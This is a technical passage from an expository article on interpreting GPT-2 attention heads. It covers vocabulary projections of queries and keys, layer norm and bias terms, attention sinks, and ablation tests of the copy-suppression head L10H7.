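Pruning could also mislead, as Katz and Belinkov acknowledge, because the less active parts it leaves out may matter. But when they compared one graph with an earlier study that had intervened in GPT-2 small, the two largely agreed.

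*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by estimating how much each head and source token contributes to the attention block's output, and it shows these contributions next to the attention weights. A head's contributions add up to its estimated importance, so they are small when the head barely affects the result, even though its attention weights always add up to 1. The tool also lists the tokens a head suppresses. It estimates importance without intervening in the model, which makes it about 100 times faster than methods that replace activations one by one.

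### Before and after layer norm

Katz and Belinkov also used the logit lens to study the inputs to attention heads. They decoded the hidden states from their 100 prompts before and after the layer norm at the start of each attention block.

Before layer norm, the ten most probable tokens for the average hidden state in layer 15 of GPT-2 medium included "the", "not", "a" and "India". After layer norm, "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond" had replaced those four. Katz and Belinkov conclude that layer norm acts as a "semantic filter", which removes function words before the hidden state reaches the heads. The layer norm before the MLP block had a similar effect.

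A token's high initial probability does not seem to be enough to explain why its probability fell after layer norm. "Microsoft" was also highly probable before layer norm, but its probability rose afterwards. Random vectors also showed a different pattern of changes.

The filter also affects content words. In layer 23, the tokens that lost the most probability included "English", "Russian" and "German" as well as "the" and "a". In layer 13, "not" and "the" were still among the top ten tokens after layer norm.

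The mathematics shows which part of layer norm must be responsible. The logit lens applies the model's final layer norm, LN_f, to whatever it decodes. If the earlier layer norm, LN_1, only centred and rescaled the hidden state, the final one would cancel its effect:

LN_f((x − mean) / σ) = LN_f(x)

The change in words must come from LN_1's learned gains and offsets, because without them the two lists would be identical, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

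This also reconciles the result with a later finding that seems to contradict it. Baroni and colleagues removed layer norm's division by the standard deviation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one layer norm after another while training the model for a few hundred more steps. In GPT-2 medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept normal layer norm. The modified models kept the gains and offsets, so they could still filter words in the way Katz and Belinkov describe.

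Decoding a vector after LN_1 requires some caution, because the model passes this vector only to W_Q, W_K and W_V, never to the unembedding. Merging the gains and offsets into these matrices and their biases makes the "filter" part of how each head projects the residual stream, rather than a separate step between two lists of words.

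## Projecting query and key vectors

Values decode to sensible words once W_O has mapped them into the residual stream. Queries and keys never pass through W_O, so one has to use the head's other two matrices. For a destination i and a source j, the projections are

projected query: p_i = q_i W_K^T

projected key: r_j = k_j W_Q^T

If x_i and x_j are the two hidden states after layer norm, the attention score is

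s_ij = q_i · k_j / 8 = p_i · x_j / 8 = r_j · x_i / 8

The projected query p_i is the direction at the source position that raises the head's attention score, and the projected key r_j is the direction at the destination position that does the same. Decoding p_i should show which words would attract attention from position i, and decoding r_j should show which words would attend to position j.

GPT-2's biases add a term to each version of the formula. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) works out how these biases affect attention. If the query and key include their biases b_Q and b_K, the product q_i · k_j equals p_i · x_j + q_i · b_K. The extra term is the same for every source, so softmax cancels it. The product also equals r_j · x_i + k_j · b_Q, where the extra term differs between sources. A projected query thus contains everything about the destination that affects where the head attends,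 but a projected key can omit a general tendency to attend to its source.

Layer norm makes this interpretation less exact. Attention scores depend on the dot product between a projected query and hidden states normalized by the layer norm in the head's own layer, so a ranking by attention score should use that layer's gains. The logit lens uses the final layer norm's gains instead.

### The overlap test

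Katz and Belinkov expected the queries, keys and values of a head to share some top tokens. They tested this in an appendix to *VISIT*, using the same model (GPT-2 medium) and 100 correctly answered prompts as in their work on values. They compared queries with keys, and each key with the value from the same source token, since attending to a key brings in that value.

They decoded the queries and keys in two ways, directly with the logit lens and through the QK matrix, as p_i and r_j. They always passed the values through W_O. Measured by I_50, there was almost no overlap in any of the four comparisons, in clear contrast to the results for values and head outputs. The results are plotted as curves alongside the chance levels for random lists and random vectors, with no averages in the text.

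Katz and Belinkov offer two explanations. One is that queries, keys and values carry different meanings, which would let a head associate unrelated ideas, such as keys about sports with values about the weather. The other is that the logit lens doesn't work on queries and keys because they belong to a different space from the rest of the model. In support of this, they point out that the model never adds queries or keys to the residual stream and uses them only to calculate attention scores. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also identify the assumption of a shared space as the main limitation of vocabulary projection.

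After briefly looking at individual examples, Katz and Belinkov thought the difference in meaning might be real. They ran the prompt about Mary and John through GPT-2 small and looked at the layer 10 head that ranks "Mary" last. The key with the highest attention score decoded to "Mary" through the QK matrix. They compare this to an if statement: if the input strongly means "Mary", reduce that meaning somewhat. Their flow graph therefore shows projected queries and keys by default, though users can merge them with the values.

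### A match between different words

The algebra of attention allows a query and a key to match perfectly without sharing any top tokens. Katz and Belinkov don't consider this simpler explanation.

The direct readings can be set aside first because their overlap depends on the head's arbitrary coordinates. Take the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1). Multiplying the query's coordinates by √3 and 1/√2, and dividing the key's coordinates by the same numbers, turns both vectors into (1.73, 1.41) without changing their dot product, so they would decode to identical lists. The same is possible for any single query and key with a positive dot product, so a low overlap in the direct reading is not evidence of what the head matches.

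Projections through the QK matrix don't have this problem, but we use them to answer different questions. Suppose a model has four tokens, "France", "French", "Paris" and "Lyon", with embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). We leave out layer norm and give the head a width of 1, so we don't need to divide the score by the square root of the width. W_Q is the column (4, 3, 0, 0) and W_K is the column (0, 0, 4, 3).

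The query of "France" is 4 and the key of "Paris" is 4, so "France" gives "Paris" a score of 16. It gives "Lyon" 12 and itself 0. In a text that contains "Lyon", "Paris" and then "France", the head at "France" puts 98% of its attention on "Paris". Multiplying the query by W_K^T and the key by W_Q^T gives these token scores:

| Vector | "France" | "French" | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
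| Projected query of "France" | 0 | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| Projected key of "Paris" | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Both lists are easy to interpret. The query from "France" matches French cities, and the key from "Paris" matches words for the country. The lists have zero overlap at k = 2, even though two random pairs from a four-token vocabulary would share half their tokens on average. The overlap would be high only for a head that matches similar tokens, such as one that attends to earlier copies of the current word.

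An attention head can learn to match vectors that point in unrelated directions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head on a toy task in which it had to pick one of 16 items. The right item had the same underlying features as a "selector" vector, but the items and the selector encoded those features with different random matrices. The head reached 99% accuracy in most settings.

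The comparison of keys with values has the same flaw. If the head in the example copies its source, the value of "Paris" decodes to "Paris", while its key decodes to "France" and "French". The tokens decoded from the key describe which destinations will attend to "Paris", and those decoded from the value describe what these destinations will receive. This is close to Katz and Belinkov's idea that the vectors carry different meanings, but the association between the meanings doesn't have to be as odd as that between sports and weather.

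The model never adds queries and keys to the residual stream, but this is also weak evidence that they occupy a separate space. A vector that only reads from the stream can still point towards words. Dar and colleagues found that many MLP keys decode to clear topics, even though the model never adds those keys to the stream either.

### Suppressed tokens and effective embeddings

I_50 can fail to show that a key and a value concern the same word. Suppose a head attends to "Paris" in order to lower its score, and writes (0, 0, −1, 0). "Paris" then ranks below every other token in the value's list, so a key that decodes to "Paris" would have no match at the top of that list. The same happens in Katz and Belinkov's example, where "Mary", the word they found meaningful, adds nothing to the overlap.

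The choice of embedding also affects the token ranking. A query might match the effective embedding of "Paris" very well even though "Paris" ranks low in an ordinary logit-lens list. Ranking the tokens with p_i Ê^T instead of p_i E^T avoids this.

A projected key still needs E if the head responds to predicted words, like L10H7 in the "Mary" example. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7's QK matrix matches a token with itself less well when both query and key use effective embeddings. This explains why an ordinary logit-lens list could show "Mary" for the key. For the same reason, the head's projected queries should be harder to read from such a list.

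### Comparing a query with what it attends to

The score formula suggests that it is better to compare the projected query with the source's hidden state than with the projected key, because the model multiplies the projected query by the hidden state and never by the projected key. The words for the projected query and the hidden state should therefore agree. In the toy example, "Paris" is the top word for both the projected query of "France" and the hidden state of "Paris", which gives an I_1 of 1. The projected key of "Paris" also agrees with the hidden state of "France".

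For GPT-2, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose a head and a destination, and find the source with the highest attention weight. Leave out the first position, since McCormick found that most heads attend to it by default.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of all the sources from the hidden state of the chosen one. Softmax ignores whatever the sources have in common, so only the difference can explain the head's choice.
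3. Decode the projected query and this difference, and calculate I_50.
4. Repeat the comparison with sources in the same prompt that the head ignored, and with sources from other prompts.

If the attended source overlaps more with the projected query than the ignored sources do, the head matches at least partly on something expressible in the vocabulary. One can also run the test in reverse, comparing the projected key with the destination's hidden state.

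Because of the issue with effective embeddings, a variant that doesn't decode the source is worth adding. It ranks every token by p_i Ê^T and checks whether the attended token ranks higher than the ignored ones. This variant would miss cases where the source's hidden state has picked up information from other words, as "Aires" does from "Buenos".

A low overlap would be more informative here than in the original test, but it still wouldn't prove that the head ignores meaning. The dot product sums contributions from the whole hidden state, and many small contributions can produce a high score without affecting the top 50 tokens.

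Katz and Belinkov didn't run this test, but their "Mary" example is consistent with it. At the last token of the prompt, layer 10 is the first layer where "Mary" is the top token of the attention block's normalised input. The destination's hidden state and the projected key therefore decode to the same word, as they should if the head attends to "Mary" because the model is about to predict it. This is a single hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often the two match.

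### Readable queries and keys in GPT-2 small

Other projections onto GPT-2's vocabulary give a mixed picture. Molina took the 100 most common English nouns, applied each layer's own layer norm to their embeddings, and multiplied the results by the QK matrices of layers 0, 5 and 11. Each projected query then gave a list of the tokens with the highest dot products. These are the top three for some of the heads:

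| Head | "time" | "life" | "world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | time, time, Time | Life, life, life | World, world, world |
| L0H2 | cinematic, Priest, priest | Notre, fetal, abortion | 1914, Churchill, 1916 |
| L0H7 | Show, bed, Movie | pro, wild, Wild | Disc, West, West |
| L5H9 | post, market, destinations | She, steal, etc | strategy, pd, budget |
| L11H8 | ove, HTTP, metaphysical | spiritual, metaphysical, bio | Endless, metaphysical, Marvel |

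In L0H1, a word's query matches copies of the same word. In L0H7, it matches the beginnings of compounds that the word completes, as in "Showtime", "bedtime", "wildlife" and "Westworld". The L0H7 lists resemble the "France" and "Paris" example because the query for "time" decodes to "Show" rather than "time".

Molina found no meaningful patterns at layers 5 and 11 and suggests that these layers respond to something more complex. A few lists, such as those of L11H8, do seem related to the input word. But the experiment used single embeddings, which are a poor substitute for the hidden states that later layers receive, so it can't show that real queries in those layers are unreadable.

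The same study's decoding method misleadingly makes values look easier to read than queries. Most heads at layer 5 turned "life" and "world" into variants of themselves, but Molina had added each head's output to the original embedding before decoding, which gave the input word an advantage it did not have in the query lists.

The clearest observations on real hidden states come from McCormick, who decoded the projected keys and the values of every head in GPT-2 small for the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run". McCormick first applied each layer's own layer norm to the vocabulary. Few projected keys were meaningful, and most of those were in layer 0. Heads whose keys, values and attention weights all made sense together were rare. Usually only the key or only the value was readable.

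In head L5H10, one of the rare exceptions, several tokens attended to "player". The key for "player" decoded to words such as "teammates" and "scored", and its value to words such as "athlete" and "injury". Both lists are about sport, but the quoted words have no token in common, so I_k would not count them as overlap.

In L9H8, the value of "baseball" had a clear meaning and the head's attention looked sensible, but the key decoded to nothing recognisable. McCormick thinks this suggests that the key matches some signature in the hidden states that isn't about word meaning. The key could also have a meaning that the lens fails to decode, and one sentence isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

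Projected queries from real text look even noisier. In *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections*, McCormick gave GPT-2 small the prompt "While formerly a Democrat, in next year's election, the senator intends to" and decoded the projected query at the last token for all 144 heads. Some of the resulting token lists in layer 0 consist of function words such as "to", "for" and "from". A few lists from later layers contain political words, such as "President" and "Republican" in L9H0 and "proposals" and "government" in L10H7. Many others contain fragments and garbled characters.

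The scores give little support to the chatbot-written commentary on that page, which describes a shift from grammar in the early layers to politics in the later ones. The political lists it highlights have top cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.15. If GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings were independent random vectors, the one closest to any given direction would have a similarity of about 0.15. The real embeddings share a common component, so this is only a rough guide, but a list with such low scores could easily contain a few relevant words by chance. One of the highest scores shown, 0.28, is for a head in the last layer, L11H11, whose list starts with "up", "on", "in" and "out".

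The code also multiplies the raw hidden state by the QK matrix without applying the layer's own layer norm or the biases, so the lists don't decode the exact queries GPT-2 computes. This may account for some of the noise.

### Are queries and keys in a separate space?

Two studies from 2026 give more direct evidence on the idea of a separate space. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the parts of the residual stream that GPT-2 small's heads use. Every projected query lies in the 64-dimensional span of W_K's columns, and every projected key lies in the 64-dimensional span of W_Q's columns. A head can write only to the 64 dimensions spanned by its output weights.

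The overlap score for two such subspaces is the sum of the squared cosines of their 64 principal angles, so it ranges from 0 to 64. Random subspaces would score about 64²/768, or 5.3, on average. Across pairs of heads, the scores between output weights and query or key weights, and between query and key weights, were distributed very differently from random ones. For example, the output weights of L8H10 overlap strongly with the query weights of L9H6, a connection that earlier experiments had also found.

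Queries and keys therefore depend on directions that other heads write to, which is evidence against their using a space isolated from the rest of the model. But those directions may not be readable as words. Yamagiwa and colleagues list tokens only for the output weights, and even from those lists they found it hard to infer a head's function. The list for L10H6 contains many political words, but it isn't clear that the head makes such words more likely.

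Lee and colleagues looked at queries and keys in the head's own coordinates, in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They studied heads that pick out the members of a category, for example the fruits in a mixed list. For 2,000 prompts, they multiplied the query at the last token by the keys of the listed items to get a matrix for each pair:

ΔC = average of q^T k for items in the category − average of q^T k for other items

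The singular vectors of ΔC give the directions in which the query and key match because of the category. Each of five categories needed only one direction. In the five-dimensional space these directions span, queries lined up with keys for the same category. However, the largest difference in that space was between queries and keys, regardless of category.

This partly supports both of Katz and Belinkov's explanations. Queries and keys occupy separate regions of the head's space, but they share a recognisable meaning along a few directions. A token list for the whole vector would mix those directions with everything else in it.

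To test whether these directions affect attention, the team swapped the five-dimensional parts of two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, in 1,000 other prompts. Much of the attention moved from one key to the other. Swapping random five-dimensional parts had far less effect. Some attention stayed in place, so the head must also use features that the method didn't capture.

The method should carry over to GPT-2, but the apparent alignment between queries and keys could differ between equivalent versions of the model, because a head's coordinates are less constrained in GPT-2 than in Llama and Qwen. The number of directions in ΔC would be the same in each version.

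Lee and colleagues also tested prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and end with a question such as which box the jam is in. Some heads found the right box using both the object's identity, which took up nine or ten dimensions, and its place in the list, which took up two or three. Swapping both parts between two keys moved most of the attention to the other box. When a head attends to the second box in a list because of its order, there may be no reason to expect its projected query to rank any particular word first.

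## What a token table leaves out of the attention score

A QK table has one entry for each pair of tokens, but GPT-2's attention scores also depend on the head's biases, layer norm and the positions of the two tokens. These can outweigh the match between the tokens.

### The four terms

With its biases included, a head computes

q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q

k_j = x_j W_K + b_K

where x_i and x_j are hidden states after layer norm. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

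8 s_ij = x_i W_QK x_j^T + b_Q W_K^T x_j^T + x_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q b_K^T

| Term | Depends on | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| x_i W_QK x_j^T | Destination and source | Favours particular pairs |
| b_Q W_K^T x_j^T | Source only | Favours some sources for every destination |
| x_i W_Q b_K^T | Destination only | None |
| b_Q b_K^T | Neither | None |

As with projected queries, softmax cancels the terms that contain the key bias b_K. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi derived this expansion in *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) and concluded that the key bias can always be omitted.

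Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür confirmed this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) by training GPT-2 small from scratch three times with key biases and three times without. The average test loss was 2.9251 with them and 2.9250 without. They also replaced the biases of RoBERTa-large, another language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Its accuracy on a sentiment test stayed at 96.4% with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases.

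A token table approximates the pair term but omits the query-bias term, the head's general tendency to attend to a source token regardless of the query. A projected key can miss this tendency. The dot product of a token's embedding with b_Q W_K^T, a vector in the residual stream, is how much the bias adds to that token's score. The head's arbitrary coordinates cancel here too, so one can decode this vector as a ranked list of tokens or add its 50,257 scores to every row of the QK table. The correction matters more for some heads than for others, and L10H7 hardly depends on its biases.

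### Rows, columns and softmax

Suppose the scores from the destination token "the" to "cat", "sat" and "on" are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the attention weights for these scores, and the weights after we add a constant to the whole row or to one column.

| Change | Scores | "cat" | "sat" | "on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Add 5 to the row | 7, 6, 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
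| Add 2 to the column for "on" | 2, 1, 2 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Adding a constant to a whole row of attention scores doesn't change the softmax output, but adding a positive constant to a column raises that source's score relative to the others for every destination.

Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) note in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* that adding c to a column multiplies the source's weight by e^c before softmax normalises the row. In the example, the weight of "on" grows by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4, relative to the other two. They studied vision transformers, which process pieces of an image instead of words. When they fine-tuned these models with an extra learned score for each column, that score came to approximate the column's average attention score, especially in deeper layers.

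Adding a constant to every entry in one row of a QK table leaves the head's attention unchanged, but it can distort a list of the table's largest entries. If we added 1,000 to every entry in the row for "Whilst", that row would probably fill the whole top 50. Subtracting each row's average removes such constants. The rows can still differ in how widely their scores spread, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put different destinations on a common scale.

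A high entry also has no effect unless both tokens occur in the text, with the source at or before the destination. GPT-2 processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so at most about 2% of a row's entries can enter the softmax together. If "cat" is missing from the example, "sat" receives 73% of the attention despite its lower score. Attention to repeated tokens also adds up, so ten copies of "on", each with a score of 0, would together receive more attention than one "cat" with a score of 2.

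The top pairs in a table show which tokens a head would match if every token in the vocabulary were present. To predict the head's attention in a real text, one has to compare the entries for the tokens in that text.

### Folding layer norm into the weights

The vectors x_i and x_j have already passed through layer norm, whereas a simple token table uses raw embeddings. For a hidden state h with standard deviation σ, layer norm computes

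LN(h) = (h / σ) C diag(γ) + β

Here C is the matrix that subtracts the mean, diag(γ) multiplies each coordinate by its learned gain, and β contains the learned offsets. The head then multiplies the result by W_Q and adds b_Q, so we can combine the fixed steps into one matrix and one bias:

q = (h / σ) W_Q′ + b_Q′

W_Q′ = C diag(γ) W_Q

b_Q′ = β W_Q + b_Q

The same works for keys. The folded QK matrix is

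W_QK′ = C diag(γ) W_QK diag(γ) C

Layer norm's offsets become part of the query bias, so a head can have a query-bias term even if b_Q is zero. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this folding to rewrite GPT-2's attention score. Without the terms that softmax cancels, it is

8 s_ij = h_i W_QK′ h_j^T / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q′ W_K′^T h_j^T / σ_j

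Only the LayerNorm standard deviations remain outside the model's weights. Dividing by σ_j rescales every term that depends on source j. Dividing by σ_i rescales the pair term for every source. This changes the attention weights, unlike adding a constant to the row. For example, halving the scores 2, 1 and 0 lowers the weight of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51. A larger σ_i also shrinks the pair term relative to the query-bias term, so the attention weights depend more on the source tokens alone.

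Baroni and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 to work without this division. Folding leaves nothing out in those models, but their weights differ from the original's.

### Tokens and positions in the first layer

In layer 0, each hidden state is the sum of a token embedding e and a position vector π, so we can calculate σ without running the model. Substituting e + π for h splits the score into six parts. Kamoda and colleagues calculated these for the 12 heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. In the table, b stands for b_Q′ W_K′^T, and the formulas omit the division by the standard deviations.

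| Part | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Token and token | e_i W_QK′ e_j^T | Identical or related tokens, depending on the head |
| Position and position | π_i W_QK′ π_j^T | Nearby sources, with wave-like variation |
| Bias and position | b π_j^T | Later sources |
| Bias and token | b e_j^T | Rarer tokens, in several heads |
| Position and token | π_i W_QK′ e_j^T | Little effect |
| Token and position | e_i W_QK′ π_j^T | Little effect |

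Kamoda and colleagues measured how much each part of the attention score matters by subtracting it from the score and computing the KL divergence between the new and original attention weights. The token table covers only the first part, but three of the parts it omits also had a substantial effect.

Two of those three make the heads attend to nearby tokens. The bias-and-position part rises almost steadily with the position of the source, and because GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens, the latest available source is also the nearest. The position-and-position part is also higher for nearby sources. For a destination at position 500, applying softmax to the sum of the two concentrated attention on the last few tokens, and the wave pattern almost disappeared.

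The team checked this prediction on web text. L0H7's attention to nearby tokens roughly matched the prediction from its position parts, but L0H1's did not. They attribute the difference to L0H1's strong preference for identical tokens. Its token-and-token scores range from −47 to 127, compared with −35 to 31 in L0H7.

Attention to nearby tokens could help GPT-2 combine the pieces of a word that its vocabulary splits. For this, a head should also prefer pieces that belong together, and the token-and-token part of L0H7 has this preference. These are some of its highest-ranked sources among all 50,257 tokens:

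| Destination | Sources, with rank |
|---|---|
| "iens" | " sap" (1), "Al" (2), " al" (5) |
| "yo" | "Tok" (1) |
| " Korea" | " North" (1), " South" (3) |
| " Einstein" | " Albert" (1) |
| " chloride" | " aluminum" (1), " copper" (3), " sodium" (7) |

Since these examples are hand-picked, Kamoda and colleagues also scored every head in the layer. For each destination token, they tested how well the head's ranking separated the tokens that often come directly before it in web text from other tokens. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score 0.5. L0H7 had the highest average, 0.88, followed by L0H11 with 0.81. L0H1 scored 0.40, as expected for a head that attends to identical tokens. The results agree with Molina's lists for these two heads.

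The analysis also shows that the tokens whose long embeddings inflate their entries in a simple token table tend to be rare. Apart from this distortion, the query bias gives rare tokens a real advantage in some heads, which the simple table omits. In L0H7, the rank correlation between a token's frequency and its bias-and-token score is −0.68.

These findings apply only to the first layer, where the inputs are known in advance. They also don't explain how GPT-2 avoids combining neighbouring tokens that are already complete words.

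### Attention to the first position

The first position is an exception to the preference for nearby tokens. Many heads in GPT-2 give it a large share of their attention regardless of the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

In layer 0, Kamoda and colleagues trace the first position's relatively high score to layer norm, which divides by the standard deviation. The position vector for the first position has an unusually large standard deviation, and the scores for that position are negative before the division. Dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, which raises it relative to other negative scores. With invented numbers, −20 becomes −10 when divided by 2, but −4 when divided by 5. In long texts, nearby tokens can still score higher than the first position.

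In later layers, the query bias plays a major part. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, describe how this works in GPT-2 small:

1. The first MLP block transforms the position vector for position 0. The sum of the original vector and the block's output for it has extremely large values in three of its 768 coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
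2. In almost all layers, the vector b_Q W_K^T also has its largest values in those coordinates.
3. The dot product of the two is therefore large, and it raises the score of the first position for every destination.

This account treats the position vector as if it passed through the first MLP block without the token embedding. To check this approximation, Ran-Milo and colleagues measured how adding the position vector to a token embedding changes the block's output. At position 0, the change had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their approximation. The median similarity fell to 0.76 when they included layer norm and the first attention block.

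They then tested the mechanism on 300 texts, 100 each from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code, all cut to 40 tokens. Across all heads in layers 3 to 10, tokens in the second half of each text gave the first position an average attention of 0.563, whereas evenly spread attention would give about 0.03. The table shows how this average changed when they altered the model.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
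|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Swap the transformed position vectors of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Skip all MLP blocks | 0.283 |
| Set the key weights for the three large coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Control: swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
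| Control: set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Control: set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

The controls make the result convincing. Removing the first token's embedding had almost no effect, so the attention depends on the position, not the word there. Both swaps took place in the output of the first MLP block, but only the swap of the transformed vectors made a difference. Skipping all the MLP blocks is weaker evidence because it disrupts much else in the model.

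The query bias can't be the whole explanation, since 0.251 is still far more than an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. Layer norm's offsets are one candidate, because they add β W_Q to the query even when b_Q is zero.

A QK table has no row or column for a position, so it cannot represent a head's preference for the first position. If a head gives 56% of its attention to that position, the table can at best describe how the head divides the other 44%.

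The head's output may be less affected than its attention weights. Kamoda and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in GPT-2 medium, where the value vector at the first position was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Attending there may therefore let a head add very little to the residual stream when it finds no good match.

Other models must produce the same pattern differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to transformers that have no query biases, no MLP blocks or no position vectors and still attend strongly to the first position.

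## Testing projections against what the model does

A readable list of tokens is only a hypothesis about what a head does. The easiest test checks whether the list agrees with another part of the model more than a baseline does, as with the overlap scores. A pass makes coincidence unlikely, but two vectors can share tokens without affecting the model's output. A stricter test uses the list to predict what the head does on real text, such as which logits it lowers. The strictest test removes everything the head does except what the list describes and measures how much the model's predictions change.

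McDougall and colleagues ran all of these tests on one head, L10H7 in GPT-2 small. This head lowers the logits of words that the model predicts will repeat, a behaviour they call copy suppression.

### The hypothesis about L10H7

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but GPT-2's earlier layers also predict "love", which has just appeared. At "and", L10H7 attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit for "love", leaving more probability for "war".

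To see how typical this is, the team used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. They sampled from the 5% of cases where L10H7 had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model's predictions. They counted a case as copy suppression if one earlier token met three conditions:

- It was among the model's ten most likely next tokens before L10H7, according to the logit lens.
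- It was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Eighty percent of the sampled cases met all three criteria. For example, in "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the head suppresses another "Adobe" just before "passwords".

### Evidence from the weights

If L10H7 suppresses whatever it attends to, each token should have a very low entry for itself in the head's OV table. McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for the source tokens and found that the token itself was among the ten lowest entries in its row for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "their", whose embeddings tend to be shorter than average.

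Each row of the QK table should have its largest entry on the diagonal, because a destination that predicts "love" should attend to an earlier "love". This was true of 95.72% of rows when the table used the ordinary embedding for the predicted token and the effective embedding for the source token.

L10H7 responds to a token that the model predicts, and it matches this token less well when it is only the current one. GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, so the head might instead give high scores to any two similar vectors. If it did, using effective embeddings on both sides should work at least as well, since each token would be compared with an identical vector. But with effective embeddings on both sides, the diagonal entries ranked much lower in their rows.

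L3H0, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern and did better with effective embeddings on both sides. For the heads that copy names, the median rank of the diagonal entries was 561 at best.

These controls are other heads of GPT-2 small rather than random or shuffled matrices, but chance levels are easy to calculate. In a matrix unrelated to the tokens, the diagonal entry would be among the ten lowest in its row about 0.02% of the time and the largest in about one row in 50,000.

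The team also ran the QK test, which uses the model's weights, on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that most strongly lower the correct answer's score when the model runs a separate task with names.

### Predictions on real text

The OV table is calculated as if the head attends to a single token whose hidden state contains nothing else. To check the table, McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on web text and collected every case where L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of them, the source was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. This is close to the 84.70% calculated from the weights, even though hidden states in layer 10 also contain information from other words.

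Counting exact tokens somewhat understates the match. The source was the most suppressed token in about 36% of cases. In another 42.00%, it was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first, and in nine out of ten of those cases the most suppressed token was a close relative of the source, such as "prison" for "prisons". L10H7 seems to suppress a word together with its variants.

The QK table did worse in its test. The team took the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most in cases where the head was especially useful, and kept only the part of each key input that lies along the token's effective embedding. Attention to these tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. When the team instead replaced the source with its hidden state from a run in which tokens could attend only to themselves and the first position, the median drop was 0.06. The effective embedding therefore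 misses part of what makes the head attend to a source.

### Keeping only the described behaviour

The third test measures how much of L10H7's effect would remain if the head did only copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues built an ablation with two parts that can be used together or separately.

The OV part of the ablation restricts what the head writes. The head's output is a sum of one vector per source token, and the ablation projects each vector onto the embedding of its source token. It keeps the projection only if it points opposite to the embedding, which lowers that token's logit. Suppose the embedding of "love" is (0, 2) and the head writes (3, −4) when it attends to "love". The ablation keeps (0, −4), but it would keep nothing if the head had written (3, 4). This is a severe restriction, because the head can normally write in 64 dimensions.

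The QK part uses the logit lens to rank earlier tokens by how strongly the model predicts them at the destination. It keeps the head's output from the top 5% of these tokens and replaces the output from the rest with averages.

To score the result, the team compared it with removing the head's output altogether. For each prediction, they calculated the KL divergence from the model's normal output to its output under the ablation, then averaged over web text:

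effect kept = 1 − D_filtered / D_removed

D_removed is the average divergence when mean ablation removes the head's direct contribution to the logits, and D_filtered is the average when the ablation keeps only copy suppression. If these were 0.10 and 0.02, the score would be 80%. A score of 100% would mean that the model's predictions didn't change when the ablation kept only copy suppression.

The full ablation kept 76.9% of the effect. The OV part alone kept 81.1% and the QK part alone kept 95.2%, so most of what the description misses concerns what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the full ablation kept 88.1%.

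These scores cover only L10H7's direct effect on the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. When the team applied the same procedure to all the heads in layers 9 to 11, L10H7 scored highest. But many others scored above 50%, so its 76.9% is less remarkable than it would be if other heads scored near zero.

Using KL divergence probably helps too, because it gives little weight to changes in unlikely tokens, and the QK part keeps only the sources to which the model assigns a high probability of coming next. If L10H7 changes the logit of an unlikely word that turns out to be correct, this affects the loss much more than the divergence.

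McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the loss. The ablation kept 82% of the average change in loss, but only 45% when they ignored the sign of each change. L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and increases and decreases in loss can cancel out in the first figure, so the second is a better guide to individual predictions.

An intervention can strengthen a head instead of removing it. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues studied heads that favour a model's stored knowledge over false statements in the prompt. These heads might suppress false statements in particular or copied words in general. Strengthening them could also suppress correct facts, which supports the second explanation.

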